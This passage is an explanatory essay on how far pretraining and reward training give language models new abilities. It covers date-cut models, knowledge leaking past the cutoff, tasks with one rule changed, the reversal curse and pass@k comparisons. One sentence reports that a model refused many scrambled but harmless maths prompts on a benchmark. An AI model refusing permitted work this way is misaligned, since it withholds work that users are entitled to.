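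The failure doesn't rule out that prediction on old text could lead to programming. In the scaling studies, several abilities were absent at around 10 billion parameters but present in larger models. The old-text scores were still rising, and the garbled pages lowered them by an unknown amount. Levine and colleagues planned to train a GPT-3-level model next, and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. If larger models still managed only small edits to the examples, the case for a real limit would be stronger.

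A few Python functions in a prompt don't show how the rest of the language works, so even a very able reader would fail some of the problems. People who know no programming, given the same examples and 100 attempts, would be a fairer comparison than a model trained on code.

### Surprise at later events

To test how well talkie predicts descriptions of events later than its training text, Levine and colleagues measured its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. They divided the loss by the length of the text to get a score in bits per byte, so a 100-byte description with a total loss of 120 bits scores 1.2. Talkie's scores rose for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

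*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with several dated models on events from 1700 to 2025. The dated models' surprise began to rise around their cutoffs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, surprise stayed flat and fell slightly for recent events. The rise therefore reflects what was missing from the dated models' training text, rather than later events being harder to predict in general.

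A rise in surprise is a good check on the cutoff but a poor measure of forecasting, because the loss combines surprise at unfamiliar words with surprise at unfamiliar facts. A description of a moon landing, for example, contains both. One could test forecasting by writing several versions of each event in the same vocabulary, with a different country winning or a different law passing, and checking whether the model gives the true version a higher probability than chance. Levine and colleagues say they are still developing tests of how forecasts improve with model size and worsen for events further past the cutoff.

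Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date also doesn't ensure that it can tell the earlier decades apart. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at writing in the style of a particular decade. Its writing tended to sound more modern than real nineteenth-century passages. The paper attributes this to talkie's training text, which covers a century but probably contains more from the later years, because publishers were producing more books. The model learned the mixture, and nothing in its training required it to separate the decades.

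### Later knowledge that slips in

All these tests depend on the training text containing nothing written after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues' own model isn't quite free of later text, although they describe old-text models as free of contamination by construction. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters, when asked who was president of the United States in 1936, named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the text with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but modern documents with the wrong date can still get through, as can old books with a later introduction or footnote.

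Conversation training can also give a model habits it didn't learn from its original training text. To make talkie follow instructions, the team fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs drawn from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Anthropic's Claude to judge its answers and hold practice conversations with it. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version answered in lists. Tests of what next-token prediction taught the model should therefore use the base model, as the Python test did.

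Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of both stages of training. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters, and its training text ends in 1913. The corpus has only 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library, so they trained the model on it about two and a half times over. In conversation training, each response could use only words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

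Luo and colleagues traced two of the remaining leaks, which let TypewriterLM answer questions about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The library catalogue sometimes dates a volume of a journal or other series by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can carry a date before 1913.

They also asked dated models about 1,744 events, most of them after the models' cutoffs. A strict score required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question.

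| | Recalled, before cutoff (strict) | Recalled, after cutoff (strict) | Recalled, after cutoff (year not required) |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, conversational | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base model | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, conversational | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The leaks look tiny, but the test would miss much of what had leaked, since even the best of these models recalled only a third of the events it should have read about. The base models' scores also suggest that a model can fail a test on facts it has stored. Talkie's base model scored 2.9% because it is bad at answering questions, yet it must have stored much of what the conversational version recalled, unless the later training added it.

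### Old prose and modern tests

Dated models are also tested in a style they have hardly seen. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Luo and colleagues kept only scenes on fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude rewrite them in older prose. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

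| | Original | Timeless subjects | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Changing the subjects made little difference, but changing the style lowered the modern models' scores and raised those of GPT-1900 and TypewriterLM. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, the rewriting can't simply have made the questions harder or easier. So part of what looks like a lack of common sense in a dated model is unfamiliarity with the wording. This applies less to talkie, whose score did not change significantly with the rewriting.

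The modern model Qwen3-4B lost 12 percentage points on scenes that require the same everyday knowledge, which means that its common sense was partly tied to the way people write on the web.

### Physics after the cutoff

Levine and colleagues mention a more ambitious test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The test is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They suggest similar tests with inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 and the computing machines Alan Turing described in 1936.

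GPT-1900 is an early attempt in this direction. It has 3.29 billion parameters and a nominal cutoff of 1900. Its developer has since made a sister model, *GPT-1905*, whose training text ends just before Einstein's papers on relativity and the photon. One version of GPT-1900, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was trained further on physics texts. It then went through reinforcement learning on observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model had to reason about why the old theory fails, and it scored 0.58 on the developer's physics test.

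That score is weak evidence of what next-token prediction teaches. The training rewarded answers to the same kind of puzzle as the test, and whoever decides which answers to reward knows how the physics turned out. The version that scored 0.58 may also have learned from text written after 1900. It seems to start from the standard base model, which includes some of that text, according to the card for another version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. A fair test would give the strictly filtered base model only the observations and compare the explanations it proposes before any training with rewards.

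A model that failed such a test would have done no worse than nearly all the physicists of 1911, who had access to the same journals and didn't find general relativity either.

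## Large models tested before and after further training

Changing one rule of a task that a large model does well can test whether the model learned a general method or just the usual answers. If it learned just the usual answers, it should do much worse after the change.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tried this on 11 tasks with GPT-4 and three other models. One task was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. Base 9 has the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the example 27 + 62. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100 instead of 89.

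| GPT-4's accuracy | Usual rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, in base 10 or base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Writing Python functions, with list positions counted from 0 or from 1 | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal, with the usual setup or with knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task. GPT-4 mostly understood the new rules, since it could name the next number in base 9 90% of the time. It also did better in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), which programmers use, than in base 9. This suggests that the difference comes from familiarity, because base 9 is closer to base 10 than either of them.

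But 16 worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy in base 9 to 88.4%. GPT-4 could evidently carry out most of the procedure after seeing examples, but not reliably from a description of the rule alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models both reason and recite. They acknowledge that the changed tasks may be slightly harder in themselves, since sums in base 9, for example, tend to have more digits.

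*Executable Counterfactuals* objects that these tasks only require a model to apply a rule it has been given. Many "what if" questions also require working backwards to a fact that isn't stated. Suppose Ann paid $10 for apples at $2 each. To say what she would have paid at $3 each, you first have to infer that she bought five. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it only had to apply a change and 68.6% when it first had to infer an unstated fact.

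### Answers that are improbable as text

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to produce probable text should make more errors when the right answer is improbable text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability. One of their tests used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

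The size of the shift mattered too. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the web than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but from a shift of 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Similarly, it correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong with 7/5 and 31.

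Suppose the model's decoding favours the right word by 10 to 1, but its expectations about English favour another word by 100 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 10 to 1 for the wrong word. If more careful decoding favoured the right word by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds would be 100 to 1 for the right word. This suggests that better reasoning should reduce the effect of probability but leave some of it in the hard cases.

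That is roughly what happened with o1, a 2024 OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1 correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time. Earlier models had done far worse on at least some of the rarer task variants. But on shift ciphers, o1's accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens on improbable answers.

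### How models of 2025 and 2026 do

The best models now cope with many changes that would once have made them fail. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing every word or writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while that of two smaller open models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, fell by 53% and 47%. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. These changes affect only how a problem looks, so they test less than changing a rule does.

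Open models still have trouble with arithmetic in unusual bases. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them arithmetic problems with up to ten digits and 32 attempts at each. Every model solved every addition problem in base 10, but the models failed to solve an average of 40% of the multiplication problems in base 7. Multiplication is harder than addition in any base, so the unfamiliar base explains only part of that difference.

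Sharma and Chopra (2026) found a much larger gap in *EsoLang-Bench*, which tested models on five programming languages invented as jokes or puzzles. One of them, Whitespace, uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. The strongest models solved all 80 problems in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of the five languages, even with full documentation in the prompt. Adding three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. Python has at least 340 times as many public code repositories as any of these languages, so Sharma and Chopra treat them as outside the training distribution.

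These languages are also hard by design, and a good human programmer would struggle with them too, so their difficulty explains part of the gap. Testing models on an invented language as convenient as Python, but with different words and rules, would separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity. Wu and colleagues did something similar with a version of Python that changed only how it counts.

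Access to tools changes what a low score means. In a follow-up paper, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six coding agents that could run programs and edit files. They found that the strongest agents wrote Python programs that generated code in the unfamiliar languages. Turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one is a useful general skill, but it is different from learning the new language.

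Open-ended questions are harder to score, but they leave models room to improve. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models to trace the consequences of imaginary premises, and none came close to a perfect score. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest. All six did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where stable mechanisms often determine what follows.

### Facts learned in one direction

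Models also fail on some facts that their training text contains. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) describes the best-known case. GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions about the parents of a large set of celebrities, such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", but only 33% of the reverse questions, such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" When the researchers fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, always stated in one order, the models failed almost completely on questions that used the other order.

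*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that the common summary of the reversal curse, "a model taught that A is B doesn't learn that B is A", can mislead because swapping the names in a fact doesn't always give a valid fact. The reverse of "Alice's husband is Bob" is "Bob's wife is Alice", so a fair test has to use the inverse relation.

The training loss makes the failure less surprising. Training on the sentence "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the probability of "Bob" after "Alice's husband is". The loss on that sentence doesn't include the probability of "Alice" after "Bob's wife is". If the training text never states the fact in the reverse order, a model can predict the text perfectly and still fail to name Bob's wife. Facts about famous people usually appear in both orders, which hides the problem.

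Berglund and colleagues found that a model can answer the reverse question if the forward sentence is in the prompt, so the models can handle inverse relations such as husband and wife. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested in a controlled experiment whether the failure comes from word order in training or from an inability to handle inverse relations, and traced it to word order. Training on both orders made accuracy in the two directions nearly identical.

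Changing the training can also help, even without supplying the reversed facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added examples that link a name to itself. A one-billion-parameter model then answered 50% of reverse questions correctly, up from almost none. So the reversal curse isn't an absolute limit of left-to-right prediction.

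Masked-token training helps too, since it can hide "Alice" and train the model to predict it from "Bob". But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that this worked only when the model had to predict the first name during training. Even then, they saw little sign that the models stored one fact usable in both directions, and the internal representations looked more like two separate entries. A model can therefore pass the reversal test without having the single two-way fact that the test seems to measure.

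### Facts that no document states

Models can sometimes learn a fact that no training document contains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that gave only the distances between known cities and a city with a meaningless label. The models could then identify the unknown city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without first reasoning in writing. In other experiments, models trained on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write a definition of the function.

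The model probably made this inference, which looks harder than reversing a sentence, because doing so lowers the loss. Distances to three known cities are generally enough to locate a place. A model that has already learned where Paris is can predict all those distances by treating the new label as another name for Paris. That one small change improves its predictions on all the documents at once, and everything else it has learned about Paris then also applies to the label. By contrast, learning to reverse "Alice's husband is Bob" improves no prediction in the training data.

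The ability is unreliable, particularly in smaller models and with more complicated hidden facts. The experiments also concentrated many examples about one thing in a short fine-tuning run, on models that had already had pretraining and some post-training. In ordinary pretraining, the same documents might be scattered among trillions of tokens about other subjects. The results show that gradient descent on next-token loss can combine evidence from separate documents, but not how often it does so when training on web text.

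In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen and colleagues put made-up facts either in a model's prompt or in its fine-tuning data, then asked questions that reversed the facts or required simple deductions. The models usually generalised better from the prompt. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can attend from "Bob" in the question back to "Alice" in the facts. During training, it has to store the fact before the question appears, in a form that may not suit the question.

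Lampinen and colleagues also had a model draw conclusions from the facts in its prompt, then added those conclusions to the fine-tuning data. This improved generalisation, although the added sentences contained no new information about the invented world. People's writing helps a model in a similar way during pretraining, because it restates facts from several angles and spells out what follows from them.

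Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite on several of their tasks, where fine-tuning beat prompting. The results probably differ because the tasks do. A model can easily reverse one sentence in its prompt, but it has difficulty combining hundreds of distances without writing anything down. Gradient descent can combine them gradually over many training steps.

### New problems in late 2026

The strongest AI systems now do very well on problems whose answers can't have been in their training text. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which a system has to discover the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that when the test was released, people could solve all of the puzzles and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets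 Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

AI systems also proved major open conjectures in 2026. One was the Unique Games Conjecture, about how closely any efficient method can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. In Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, says that OpenAI's proof uses a completely new construction. A model could not produce such a result by recalling a proof from the web.

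These results show that systems first trained on next-token prediction can find things their training text doesn't contain. They don't show how much pretraining contributed, because the systems had also gone through heavy post-training, and some ran as large teams of agents. To separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training, researchers have to compare a base model with the same model after further training.

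### One attempt or many

A base model may be able to solve a problem but seldom do so, so a single attempt can underrate it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Liu and colleagues tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, on adding three-digit numbers in base 7. Its score rose from 8% with one attempt to 98% with 32. This is close to the 93% or so expected if the model had an 8% chance of solving every problem on each attempt. If it could solve only the same 8% of problems each time, its score would have stayed at 8%. On base 7 multiplication with seven or more digits, the model solved nothing in 32 attempts.

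Pass@k is a way to measure coverage, and so what later training has to work with.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the stage that teaches models to solve problems with checkable answers. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. With one attempt, the reward-trained models did better than the models they started from. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models caught up and usually did better. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its reward-trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

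In one training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. An invented case with two problems shows how both can happen:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After reward training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

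Training has made the usual approach more reliable and has almost removed a rarer approach that problem B needs. To check whether the base models were making lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest questions it had solved in one set of school mathematics problems. Of these 25 questions, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning.

Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the reward-trained model's solutions were under the base model. Those solutions had low perplexity, like the ones the base model tended to write itself. They conclude that the reasoning was already in the base model. The perplexity evidence is thin, since it comes from two competition problems with 16 solutions from each model. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised pass@k at every number of attempts, so the same small models could learn to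 solve more problems.

### Longer training and harder problems

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and took measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model beat the starting model across a wide range of attempts allowed per task, and it solved some tasks that the starting model failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. However, the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the comparison measures what more reward training adds to a reasoning model rather than to a model that has only been pretrained.

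*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains part of the disagreement by following individual problems instead of the average. During training, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, while others stopped being solvable. The losses increasingly offset the gains, so a falling average can hide progress. When the researchers trained only on the hardest group of problems, those with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

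But 256 failed attempts don't show that a model can't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The base model may therefore have already been able to solve some of the newly solvable problems, though very rarely.

Studies of the models' internals also give mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found a stable core of reasoning features that the base model already had and that reward training strengthened. On a measure of their role in reasoning, another 13 features rose from near zero early in training to clearly above zero by the end. The paper interprets these as newly built behaviours, though the features could have existed before and served another purpose. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reward training improved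 answers by changing the final output probabilities, while the models' internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning changed little.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) attributes many of the conflicting results to differences in the starting model, the task and the length of training. The order of the training problems may matter too, since *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a planned curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

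### Getting more from the base model without training

If reward training mostly makes good answers more frequent, a better way of drawing answers from the base model should achieve some of the same gains. Karan and Du tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). They left the parameters alone and sampled whole answers from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution:

$$p_\alpha(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y'\mid x)^\alpha}$$

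With $\alpha$ above 1, answers that already have a high probability under the model become more probable. The method sharpens the distribution over whole answers, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a solution can start in two ways. The first has a probability of 0.6 but leads to six different endings, each with an overall probability of 0.1. The second has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single ending. With $\alpha$ = 4, sharpening only the first token gives the second start a probability of 16%, because 0.4 is less than 0.6. Sharpening whole answers gives it 98%, because 0.4 is much more than 0.1. The method therefore favours steps that lead to a high-probability answer.

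Adding up the probabilities of all possible answers is infeasible, so Karan and Du's method repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and compares probabilities to decide whether to keep the new version. It uses extra computation but no rewards or checker. On several tests of mathematics, code and science, its single answers were nearly as accurate as those of reward-trained models, and sometimes more accurate. Its answers were also more varied. For those models and tests, much of what reward training adds to first-attempt accuracy was already available in the base model's probabilities.

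### Controlling all the training

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems so that they could control what each stage contained. Reward training raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the reward problems were a little beyond what the model could already do. Problems that were too easy improved only reliability, and the model learned nothing from problems that were far too hard.

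They also tested whether a skill carried over to a new kind of story. Reward training did little to help when pretraining had included none or almost none of these stories, but it could build on pretraining in which they made up about 1% of the text. So a small amount of relevant text in pretraining can determine whether a later stage succeeds, even though it hardly changes the average loss.

A skill can also be narrower than it seems. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) used problems designed to reveal a model's strategy. Reward training could teach a model to solve the training problems by the intended strategy, but the model sometimes fell back on a brittle alternative when the problems came from another domain. Correct answers on familiar problems, even with sound reasoning, did not guarantee that the strategy would transfer.

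### Drawing out abilities or adding them

The mathematics of reward training supports the view that it draws abilities out, up to a point. A common form of it rewards correct answers and penalises departure from the starting model. If training fully succeeded, the result would be

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ = 0.2, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of $e^5$, or 148. A chance of 1 in 100 becomes 60%. A chance of one in a million becomes only about 1 in 7,000. An answer with no probability at all under the starting model would stay that way.

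This ideal treats every problem separately, but in real training, success on one problem changes parameters that the model uses on others. The model may then start to find answers it couldn't find before, and be rewarded for them. That fits Zhang, Neubig and Yue's finding about problems just beyond the model's ability. Some training runs also leave out the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did when they compared training methods.

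For long solutions, the distinction between drawing out existing abilities and adding new ones becomes less meaningful. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in a trillion attempts, too rarely for any test to detect. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will succeed 67% of the time. The ability to prove the theorem is then new for all practical purposes, even though the base model could already do each step.

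Most of the direct comparisons used models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, and solutions short enough to sample hundreds of times. In those cases, the evidence suggests that pretraining supplies most of the steps and reward training makes the model choose them far more reliably, though reward training also adds some new steps when it is long and the problems are well chosen. The systems that proved conjectures in 2026 produced solutions so long that nobody can measure what their base models would have done with enough attempts. It would be more feasible to give a base model and its reward-trained version the same lemmas from a new proof, one at a time, and compare which ones each can prove.
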